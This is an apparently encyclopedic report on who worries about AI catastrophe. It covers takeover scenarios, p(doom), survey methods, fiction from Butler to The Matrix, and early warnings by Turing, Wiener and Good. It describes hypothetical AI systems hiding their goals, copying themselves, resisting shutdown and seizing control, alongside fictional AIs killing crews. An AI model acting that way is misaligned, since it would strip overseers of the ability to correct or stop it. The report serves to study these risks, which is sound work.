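# Who worries about AI catastrophe: the public, researchers and the industry from 1863 to 2026

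## What counts as concern about AI catastrophe

Concern about AI catastrophe is the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or permanently end human control of the future. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and several founders of computer science took up the idea in the twentieth century. For most of the time since Butler, it was confined to fiction and a small number of specialists. Today pollsters ask the public about it, academics survey AI researchers about it, and the companies that build AI discuss it openly. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post drew more than 110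 million views within days.

How many people share the worry depends on what one counts as sharing it, and that depends first on what exactly they fear.

### The two main scenarios

Experts who fear the worst generally describe two paths to catastrophe, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains for readers new to the subject. People could turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it.

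In the weapon scenario, a person stays in control of AI and uses it to kill on a huge scale. The usual example is a biological weapon. Few people know how to make one, and much of the knowledge is practical skill learned in the laboratory. An AI system can supply some of that knowledge by explaining procedures and working out why one failed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, cites a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. An attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult work, and experts disagree about how much protection these obstacles provide. Other versions of the scenario involve cyberattacks that cripple power, water or financial systems.

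In the loss-of-control scenario, people can no longer control an AI system. Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can pick up a goal slightly different from the one they intended. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example, in which researchers trained an AI agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, and nothing in training had revealed the difference. If a far more capable system had a wrong goal and access to the internet, switching it off would stop it from reaching that goal, so hiding the goal, copying itself to other computers and resisting shutdown would all help it. Bengio and colleagues argue that disaster requires three conditions at once: the system is able to undermine human control, it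 tends to use its abilities that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access to do harm. Many researchers add that AI could speed up this process by improving AI faster than people can follow.

People could also lose control of AI without any AI rebelling, if governments, firms and armies handed over one decision after another until nobody could take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include this passive ceding of control as well as cases where AI systems actively work against human control.

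### The terms

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. If humans lost control, they might survive, even comfortably, but could never again change course. A terrorist who used AI to start an epidemic that killed ten million people would not have caused an AI catastrophe, because humanity would recover. Fraud, unemployment and biased software do not count either, however much harm they do. The word "existential" does not always refer to catastrophe in this sense. Eisikovits (2023), in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, called AI an existential danger but dismissed the extinction scenarios as science fiction. He meant that people who leave judgments about hiring or lending to algorithms slowly lose the capacity to make them.

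Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bengio and colleagues define as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend; the agent that ran past the coin was misaligned. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it without more robust alignment.

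A person's own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is called their p(doom). The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have written the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum whose members often attach probabilities to their beliefs. He was referring to the end of the world in general, and he was a sceptic who wondered why people had so consistently overestimated its probability. The term survived as half-joking shorthand on the forum and among AI researchers.

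The term p(doom) spread widely in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and in the following months Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field, began to warn in public. In May the non-profit Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, as The Conversation reported. In July, Eisikovits wrote that executives and safety researchers had been trading p(doom) predictions in the past few months. In December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained the term as a morbid question going round the technology industry.

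The term p(doom) became popular without acquiring a precise meaning. One person may mean the chance that AI kills everybody within ten years, another the chance within two centuries, and a third the chance of disaster *if* somebody builds superintelligence, which could be much larger than the overall chance of disaster. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists these variants and recommends dropping the term because of them. A reader's comment below the essay describes two people who both think humans will very likely lose power to machines, and who both expect the machines not to kill everyone. One counts the loss of power as doom and answers 90%, while the other counts only extinction and answers 5%, so they wrongly believe that they disagree.

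Many people credit the expression to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, but he dislikes it too. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he objects that the number leaves out what people do to prevent the outcome, that people with the same number may expect AI to develop in very different ways, and that the figure works socially like an astrological sign. He would rather ask which policy would be just enough to prevent extinction. Others on the same page reply that a rough probability still helps people choose what to work on. Hinton, who has given estimates himself, told CNN that anyone who does so is making a wild guess. A p(doom) is best read as a summary of someone's judgment, often with no fixed definition or date, rather than as a measurement.

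### Four levels of concern

This report distinguishes between having heard of an AI catastrophe scenario, thinking it possible, ranking it above other problems, and acting on it. Someone with a high p(doom) believes catastrophe is likely, but may not treat it as a priority or do anything about it.

Ruth is an invented example, a dental hygienist in Ohio. In September 2026 she sees Coxon's post and reads a news story about it. A month later she tells a pollster that AI could wipe out humanity some day, but when he asks her to name the most important problem facing the country, she says the price of housing. She has not written to her senator, and she uses a chatbot most evenings. Ruth has heard of AI catastrophe and thinks it possible, but she does not rank it above other problems or do anything about it. A newspaper could truthfully count her among the people who believe AI might end humanity,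 though a campaign manager could sensibly ignore that belief because it won't decide her vote.

The same person can appear more or less concerned about AI catastrophe depending on the kind of question a poll uses. A likelihood question asks how probable she thinks an outcome is. A concern question asks how worried she is about it, and she may well say "somewhat" because the subject has just come up and sounds alarming. An open question lets her answer in her own words, without a list of choices, and she may not mention AI at all. Open questions measure salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on. Even within one type of question, a change of wording can move the result.

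How likely people think a catastrophe is does not determine how high they rank it among their concerns. Someone who puts the risk at 2% may rank it first because extinction can't be undone, while someone who puts it at 20% may rank it far lower because it seems distant or because there seems to be nothing one person can do. A voter who acts on the concern may donate, protest or choose a candidate. A scientist may change research topic or, like Coxon, resign, and a company may delay a product or spend money on safety that it could have spent on growth. But people may do the same things for other reasons. Someone who campaigns against a new data centre because of electricity bills may slow AI down without thinking about extinction, and Axios noted that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before the extinction debate reached them.

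### Laypeople, researchers and the industry

Laypeople are people without professional knowledge of AI. AI researchers study or develop AI techniques at universities, companies or independent institutes. The industry is the people who work at companies that build AI, especially frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Several of these companies have a safety framework, a set of published rules for what precautions to take when a model has particular dangerous abilities.

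Researchers and industry overlap. Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed Coxon's warning, leads an alignment research team at Anthropic. Coxon had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic. Christiano left OpenAI to do research elsewhere, then joined its board in the week Coxon resigned. A survey of "AI researchers" therefore includes employees with salaries and shares at stake, and a statement by "the industry" may come from a scientist who would say the same at a university. An accountant or a salesperson at an AI company, meanwhile, may know little more about alignment than Ruth does. Researchers are so few that a poll of a thousand adults will usually include one or none, so such polls provide almost no information about their views.

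The groups also interpret the same number differently. Axios observed that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can express great uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside may hear it as they would a warning from an aircraft maker's head of safety that a plane had a one-in-ten chance of crashing, which would lead passengers to get off.

### How an opinion poll works

Pollsters question a sample of a country's population, often one or two thousand adults. In a probability sample, everybody has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws addresses or telephone numbers at random. In an opt-in poll, people volunteer, usually online. In both kinds, many of the people approached do not take part. The response rate is the share of invited people who answer, and non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who do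 not. For example, a poll announced as being about AI may attract people who already follow the subject. Pollsters correct part of this bias by weighting. Suppose half of a country's adults are under 45, but only 250 of 1,000 respondents are. Each younger respondent then counts double and each older one counts two-thirds. If 60% of the younger respondents and 40% of the older ones answer yes to a question, the raw result is 45% and the weighted result is 50%. Weighting by age corrects the balance of ages, but the poll still misses people who found the subject too boring to answer.

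The margin of error describes how far a result may lie from the truth through the luck of the draw alone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, in which a share *p* gives a certain answer, it is

$$\text{margin of error} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the share in a sample and the share in the population. The factor 1.96 widens the range so that it contains the true value in about 95 of 100 samples. The margin is largest when *p* is one half, and pollsters usually report the margin for that case. With 1,000 people it is 3.1 percentage points. *Margin of error and all that*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, approximates this margin as one divided by the square root of *n*. For a Gallup poll of 1,015 people, the approximation also gives 3.1 points. Gallup announced 4, partly because pollsters round and partly because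 the formula holds only for a simple random sample.

Small groups within a poll have much wider margins of error. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), puts the margin for a subgroup of 200 people at 6.9 points. Doubling a sample from 1,000 to 2,000 people reduces the margin by only about one point. Weighting also widens the margin. The sample with too few young people carries about as much information as a simple random sample of 750, so its margin grows to 3.6 points. The margin for the change between two separate polls of 1,000 people each is about 4.4 points, so a three-point shift from one year to the next may be due to chance.

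All of this applies only to probability samples. For opt-in polls, some firms publish a "credibility interval", which looks the same but rests on assumptions that are hard to check, and AAPOR urges caution with it. Even a good random poll is less exact than its margin suggests, because the formula leaves out non-response, badly worded questions and people the pollster could never reach. *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* (Kennedy 2024) cites an analysis of more than 4,000 American state polls that proposed doubling the stated margin. That analysis could compare the polls with election results, but there is no such result to check polls about fear of AI against.

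### How an expert survey works

Choosing whom to ask is harder in an expert survey, because nobody keeps a register of AI researchers. The organisers have to make their own list, perhaps of everyone who published at certain conferences. In 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Many people enter such work because they are already worried, so his survey is a reasonable guide to what this community thinks but a poor one to what computer scientists think. His wording also covered more than extinction, since he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been.

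Organisers often email everyone on their list instead of drawing a random sample. The margin-of-error formula is then of little use, because the uncertainty comes from who replies. Suppose 15% reply, and 60% of those say they are worried. The true share on the list would be 9% if none of the non-respondents were worried and 94% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but only information about the non-respondents can narrow the range. Organisers can compare them with respondents on public facts such as seniority, country or number of publications, and weight the answers accordingly, but they cannot look up how worried the non-respondents are.

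Experts also tend to give probabilities instead of ticking "very" or "somewhat", so the choice of average matters a lot. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median (the middle answer) is 5%, but the mean (the sum divided by five) is almost 20%, mostly because of the one answer of 80%.

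## Machine takeover in fiction and the press, 1863 to 2022

People told stories about artificial servants long before computers existed. In the *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE, the god Hephaestus has golden attendants with minds and voices. In another Greek legend he makes Talos, a bronze giant that throws stones at ships approaching Crete. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) lists Talos as the first killer robot. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) became the model for stories in which a creation turns on its maker, but her creature was a single living being. Samuel Butler instead wrote about the whole human race losing to machinery in general.

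### From Butler to *The Matrix*

Butler was a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand when he sent his letter to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. *Darwin Among the Machines* treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. Machines were steadily gaining the power to regulate themselves, which Butler expected to do for them what intellect had done for humans. He thought machines would treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, rather than massacre them. Machines would need people to build, feed and mend them, at least until they could reproduce without help. Humans would lose their supremacy gradually, as more of them spent their lives tending machines. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this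 was already impossible, humanity was already enslaved.

He developed the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator visits a country where a professor's warning has led people to wreck all machinery less than 271 years old. In both works the danger comes from people's dependence on machines, not from a revolt or a malfunction. This is close to the passive ceding of control that the Singapore Consensus describes.

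The Czech playwright Karel Čapek added violent revolt, along with the word "robot", in *R.U.R.* (1920). His robots are artificial people whom a company sells as cheap labour and governments buy as soldiers. A visitor to the factory pities them and persuades a scientist to make some of them more human. These robots come to despise their masters, and the uprising kills everyone on Earth except one builder. Researchers' scenarios don't need machines to resent people. Čapek's managers are closer to those scenarios, because they see some of the danger but keep the factory running as long as orders come in.

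Isaac Asimov, an American biochemist and writer, disliked the revolt plot and called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". From the 1940s he wrote about robots with three built-in laws: they must not harm humans or let them come to harm, must obey humans unless this would cause harm, and must protect themselves unless this conflicts with the first two laws. Trouble in these stories usually comes from robots following the laws. In "Runaround" (1942), an engineer on Mercury orders an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. He gives the order casually, so it has little force, and the robot's designers have strengthened its instinct for self-protection. The robot circles the pool at the distance where the order and the instinct balance, while the engineers run out of time. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world economy conclude that humanity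 needs them and quietly push their opponents out of positions of influence. People live comfortably but no longer control their future, which would count as an AI catastrophe if it were permanent.

Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, points out in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that Asimov's laws of robotics are a storytelling device. She found it slightly terrifying that a 100-page US Navy report had referred to them. Modern developers train their systems, so they can't simply write such laws into them.

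In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find. When they plan to disconnect it, it kills four of the five crew. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name attributes the breakdown to a conflict between HAL's duty to report accurately and its orders to hide the purpose of the mission. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles to prevent war, and seals it off so nobody can interfere. Colossus links with its Soviet counterpart, fires a missile when the two governments cut the connection, and takes command of the world in the name of peace.

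HAL and Colossus both pursue tasks that people gave them and treat human interference as an obstacle, as in the loss-of-control scenario. HAL endangers only one ship. Colossus meets all three conditions that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for disaster, because it can take control, is inclined to do so and is connected to the weapons.

*The Terminator* (1984) introduced Skynet, a military computer network that starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet becomes self-aware, its frightened operators try to switch it off, and it fires missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in pods and draw energy from their bodies, while a simulated world keeps the people from noticing. The characters don't know who started the war between humans and machines, but they know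 that humans blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. *The Animatrix* (2003), a set of animated companion films, makes humans the aggressors.

In these later films the machines attack at least partly in self-defence. Researchers take seriously the possibility that an AI system would resist being shut down, but their arguments do not depend on armies of humanoid robots or on a sudden awakening, since a system could resist without consciousness or hatred. A system far more capable than its makers would also have little reason to fight a long war that a band of survivors could win.

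Misuse, the other main scenario, plays a small part in these plots, but it is the subject of *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which tiny drones with facial recognition hunt down civilians. According to Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, timed the film's release for a United Nations meeting on weapons, in the hope of a ban. The Royal Society says rebellion is more common in popular fiction partly because conflict makes a story engaging, film needs characters with visible bodies, and studios finance what resembles past successes.

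### Counting the stories

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) classified the ideas in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They found four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity. They hope for freedom from work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will stop needing one another. They hope for power over others but fear that the machines will turn against them. Cave and Dihal call this last pair "dominance" and "uprising". Control connects each hope to its fear. For example, a weapon that protects its owner becomes a threat once the owner can no longer direct it.

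An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at one of the Royal Society workshops, also identified control, or its loss, as a recurring theme in films about AI. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research, describes a study by Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues that sorted 115 fictional AIs into human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. These studies describe the kinds of story that exist but can't show which ones audiences absorb.

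### What newspapers printed

Newspapers were writing about human extinction by thinking machines before any of these films appeared. In October 1946 Viscount Mountbatten spoke about plans for an "electronic brain", and newspapers around the world reported it. Press coverage in the following years, as quoted by Oxford University Press, ranged from wild optimism to a warning that humans might become "victims of their own brain products". When the public first saw a pilot model of the ACE, a computer that Alan Turing had designed, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. Turing joked about machines overtaking humans and cited *Erewhon*, but he also discussed the danger seriously. These quotations show that the fear appeared in print, but not how common it was.

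*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) tried to measure hopes and concerns about AI in the *New York Times*. Fast and Horvitz collected every article the newspaper published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million, and picked out the over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One of the concerns was losing control of powerful AI, which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet and the film *Ex Machina*.

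They then had to decide how many workers must agree on a label before it counted. They checked the labels for one concern, military uses of AI, by hand. When they accepted any single worker's vote, 81% of the labelled paragraphs expressed the concern. When they required two votes, every label was right, but they missed 41% of the genuine cases. They chose the single vote because many concerns were rare. The archive contained only 231 mentions of losing control, fewer than eight a year.

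The share of AI articles in the *Times* that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the years before 2016. The number of such articles grew even faster, because the paper also wrote about AI far more often after 2009. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years. The rise is credible, because a steady rate of labelling errors would not produce one. Its size is less certain, because the starting point rests on a handful of articles and nobody checked the loss-of-control labels in the same way.

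An article can also mention the fear of losing control of AI without endorsing it. A 2009 article that Fast and Horvitz quote reports that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to loss of control. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind a much-reported meeting on this subject, so part of the rise may reflect what scientists were discussing rather than what readers feared. To see whether the trend went beyond one newspaper, the two researchers trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on Reddit, a large discussion site. The fear of losing control followed a similar path there. Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public, but the similarity makes it less likely that one newspaper's editors produced the trend.

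Science fiction was most strongly associated with AI in the *Times* in the early 1990s. Pintér's plausible guess is that the success of the second *Terminator* film was the reason. According to Pintér, a study of almost forty years of media discussion by Yujia Zhai and colleagues found a similar order, in which games such as chess dominated at first, films in the 1990s, and commercial products afterwards. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Chinese newspapers presented it as a threat less often than American ones did. Nathaniel Ming Curran and colleagues attributed this partly to the lack of an apocalyptic AI tradition in Chinese science fiction, but the two countries' newspapers differ in many other ways.

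### What British adults made of the stories

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) based the survey in *Scary Robots* on Cave and Dihal's categories. They gave British adults eight one-sentence stories about AI, one for each hope and fear, and asked them whether they had heard each story, how they felt about it and whether it was likely to come true. A market research firm invited all members of an online panel of more than 20,000 people, and 1,078 of them, about one in twenty, completed the survey. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents rated their feelings on a ten-point scale, and the three points at each end counted as "concerned" or "excited".

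| Story | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people in jobs and relationships (obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| AI makes daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Computers become more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Smarter weapons strengthen the military (dominance) | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
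| People prefer AI to human company (alienation) | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Medicine lets people live forever (immortality) | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| People become more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Only the stories in which AI makes life easier or longer excited more people than they worried. The uprising story was the third best known, and about twice as many people thought it likely as unlikely. But the statement they judged was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which does not mention extinction or permanent loss of control. Someone thinking of chess or arithmetic could agree without imagining a catastrophe.

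The survey also gives weak evidence about where the ideas came from. A quarter of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, but only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and every title they gave was a film or television series. Wealthier and better educated people were more likely than others to have heard the uprising story (47% against 39%). This surprised Cave and colleagues, because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI news with pictures of the Terminator.

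### Do films cause the fear?

Films may have influenced people who did not name one, so some researchers have compared viewers with non-viewers. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed 1,541 American adults in 2015, in a study that Pintér summarises. People who reported watching more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The relationship was moderate and remained after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences.

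Films may have frightened these viewers, or people who already find the subject gripping or alarming may choose such films. Something else, such as a strong interest in technology, may also lead people both to watch and to worry. Adjusting for age or education accounts only for differences that a survey has measured. Viewers also report what they watched from memory, and someone who worries about robots may recall robot films more easily.

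Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Interviewing the same people twice can show whether viewing comes before a change of opinion. They began with an open question about what first came to mind when people thought of AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction and 13% mentioned danger. The danger was often surveillance or lost jobs, and only 56 people, or 3% of the sample, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world.

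Heavy viewers were more likely to mention science fiction but no more likely to mention danger. They were no more or less supportive of AI than other people, and their viewing did not predict how their support changed by the autumn. Viewers who also followed technology news became more favourable to AI, while those who often talked about technology with friends and family became less so. These combinations added less than one percentage point to the explained variation in attitudes.

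Brewer and colleagues, however, measured support for developing, funding or banning AI, not fear of catastrophe. Six months is also a short time to detect the influence of films people may have first seen thirty years earlier.

Researchers can separate a film's effect from its audience's tastes by deciding at random who sees it and asking people's opinions beforehand. Pintér describes a study in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about robots. Nearly half then considered a technological takeover realistic, but nobody had asked them before the films, so the figure can't show that the films changed their minds. James Bingaman and colleagues instead varied short texts and pictures about AI. Support for AI was lowest among people who received a text about its dangers together with menacing images such as Skynet. This shows that fictional images can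 reinforce a message at the time people answer a survey, but the effect of a whole film months later could be larger or smaller.

In an experiment described on the political science site Good Authority, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young asked 1,000 Americans for their views on autonomous weapons and which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the film questions first, and half answered them afterwards. Answering the film questions first made no significant difference overall. People who had seen a great many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, especially when the film questions came first. The researchers controlled the order of the questions but not what people had watched, so the greater opposition among frequent viewers is a correlation.

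Comparing heavy viewers with light ones can also understate the influence of films. Many people who have never watched *The Terminator* know what it is about, and if a film has affected everybody, viewers and non-viewers will look alike. Paul Scharre, an American expert on autonomous weapons quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018), wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if the *Terminator* films did not exist. No survey can answer that, though newspapers from the 1940s suggest that the fear can arise without Hollywood films.

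There is stronger evidence that films give people vocabulary than that films make them afraid. Emmy Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger listened to 20 British discussion groups on genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology, and held 45 follow-up interviews. According to Pintér's summary, participants often brought up science fiction, but ironically, critically or as shorthand for a belief they already held, and seldom as a source of facts. Ruth, the dental hygienist, might well call Coxon's warning "like *The Terminator*" even if her worry didn't come from the film.

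### Too frightening or too silly

Critics make two nearly opposite complaints about takeover stories. One is that fiction makes people believe in a danger that is unreal or very distant. The Royal Society warned in 2018 that false fears could lead to excessive regulation, deprive people of useful technology and draw attention from existing problems such as biased decisions and threats to privacy. Isabella Hermann, whose work Pintér reviews, argues that audiences mistake dramatic devices for predictions, and that conscious robots distract them from government surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

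Kitzinger disputes the assumption about audiences. In interviews with scientists and policymakers, she found that blaming science fiction let experts dismiss public worries about a technology without discussing them. Participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought fear could also be useful, and that frightening images of nuclear power had helped make its engineers careful about safety.

The other complaint is that fiction makes a serious risk look ridiculous. A commentator in City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence* dismissed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. He called it "very early science fiction", straight out of Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. The comparison is apt, but it does not refute Bostrom. The broom floods the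 house because it is following an order that the apprentice cannot cancel, and neither the broom nor the paperclip machine needs to be hostile to do harm. Resembling an old story does not make a scenario possible or impossible, so judging it requires examining the mechanism.

Carpenter and Young's experiment bears on both complaints because it also tested the effect of calling the weapons "killer robots". The name should have raised opposition if fictional language frightened people, and lowered it if such language made the subject look silly. The researchers found no significant change in opposition, and Carpenter concluded that people feared the weapons themselves and not the label. But an armed robot is easy to picture under any name, so the result may not carry over to a superintelligence with the wrong goal, which many people can picture only from films.

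## Warnings and dismissals among computer scientists, 1950 to 2017

Before HAL appeared on screen in 1968, a handful of computer scientists had explained how a capable machine with the wrong goal could do harm. They reasoned from early programs that played draughts or proved simple theorems, and made their arguments in scientific journals and radio talks. For half a century, few of their colleagues took the subject further.

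### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing first addressed the danger in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He listed the objection that thinking machines would be so dreadful that people should hope and believe they are impossible. He thought this argument too weak to need refuting and suggested that its supporters needed consolation instead.

In 1951 Turing discussed the dreadful consequences that thinking machines might have in two talks on BBC radio. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his warning from the first, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951). Turing said that if a machine can think, it might think better than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would still feel greatly humbled. He compared this to being overtaken by pigs or rats, which would take millions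 of years if it ever happened, whereas the machines, if they came at all, would probably come within a thousand years.

Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a discussion programme. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes a passage in which he expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, he argued, though he did not say what they would do with it.

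Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he told a scientific meeting in Chicago that people were wrong to dismiss Butler's prediction, and the journal *Science* printed the lecture as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). People usually dismissed the prediction on the grounds that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, so people can always correct it. Wiener's counterexample was IBM's draughts programs, which reviewed their past games and changed the weight they gave to factors such as captured pieces and mobility, depending on which weights went with winning. After ten to twenty hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it.

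Wiener argued that people might eventually work out why such a machine acted as it did, but perhaps only long after it had acted. An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. He compared the operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but fall over because they cannot sense their body's position.

Wiener also argued that machines follow their instructions literally. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which makes so many unsold bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production. He also thought it likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because humanity would not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the scoring differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might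 win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* the same year. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. But Wiener's bottle factory doesn't need a will to cause harm, because it does exactly what its owner specified and the specification is flawed.

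I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes in the war, added the idea of runaway improvement. In 1959 he wrote that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", which might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's only slightly more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He wanted a single machine, under the control of the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict.

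The famous version of this warning is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reproduces the key passage, the paper grew out of talks at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles and a meeting of electrical engineers. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

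The argument depends on how much each generation of machines can improve on the one before. If generation *k* is better than its predecessor by a fraction *g*ₖ, ability after *n* generations is

$$C_n = C_0\,(1+g_1)(1+g_2)\cdots(1+g_n)$$

If every generation improves on the last by 50%, ability grows 58-fold in ten generations and keeps growing. If the easy improvements run out, so that the gains are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, ability never exceeds about 2.4 times its starting level. When the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed Good's argument in *The Singularity*, his central premise was that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence. Good assumed that no ceiling would get in the way. But even a process that levels off could do so well above human ability, and then Good's condition that the machine be docile would still matter.

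I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, because he thought it could solve problems that people could not. Only half a sentence in the paper dealt with the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In 1970 Good proposed an association to deal with the arrival of these machines, but nothing came of it. According to the journalist James Barrat, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over.

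### Michie's survey and the meeting at Lake Como

Good's close friend Donald Michie, another wartime codebreaker, directed a department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. In June 1972 he brought ten men together at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss what their research might do to society. Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting from archives in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*. The ten included John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", and researchers from IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, took part as a lay assessor.

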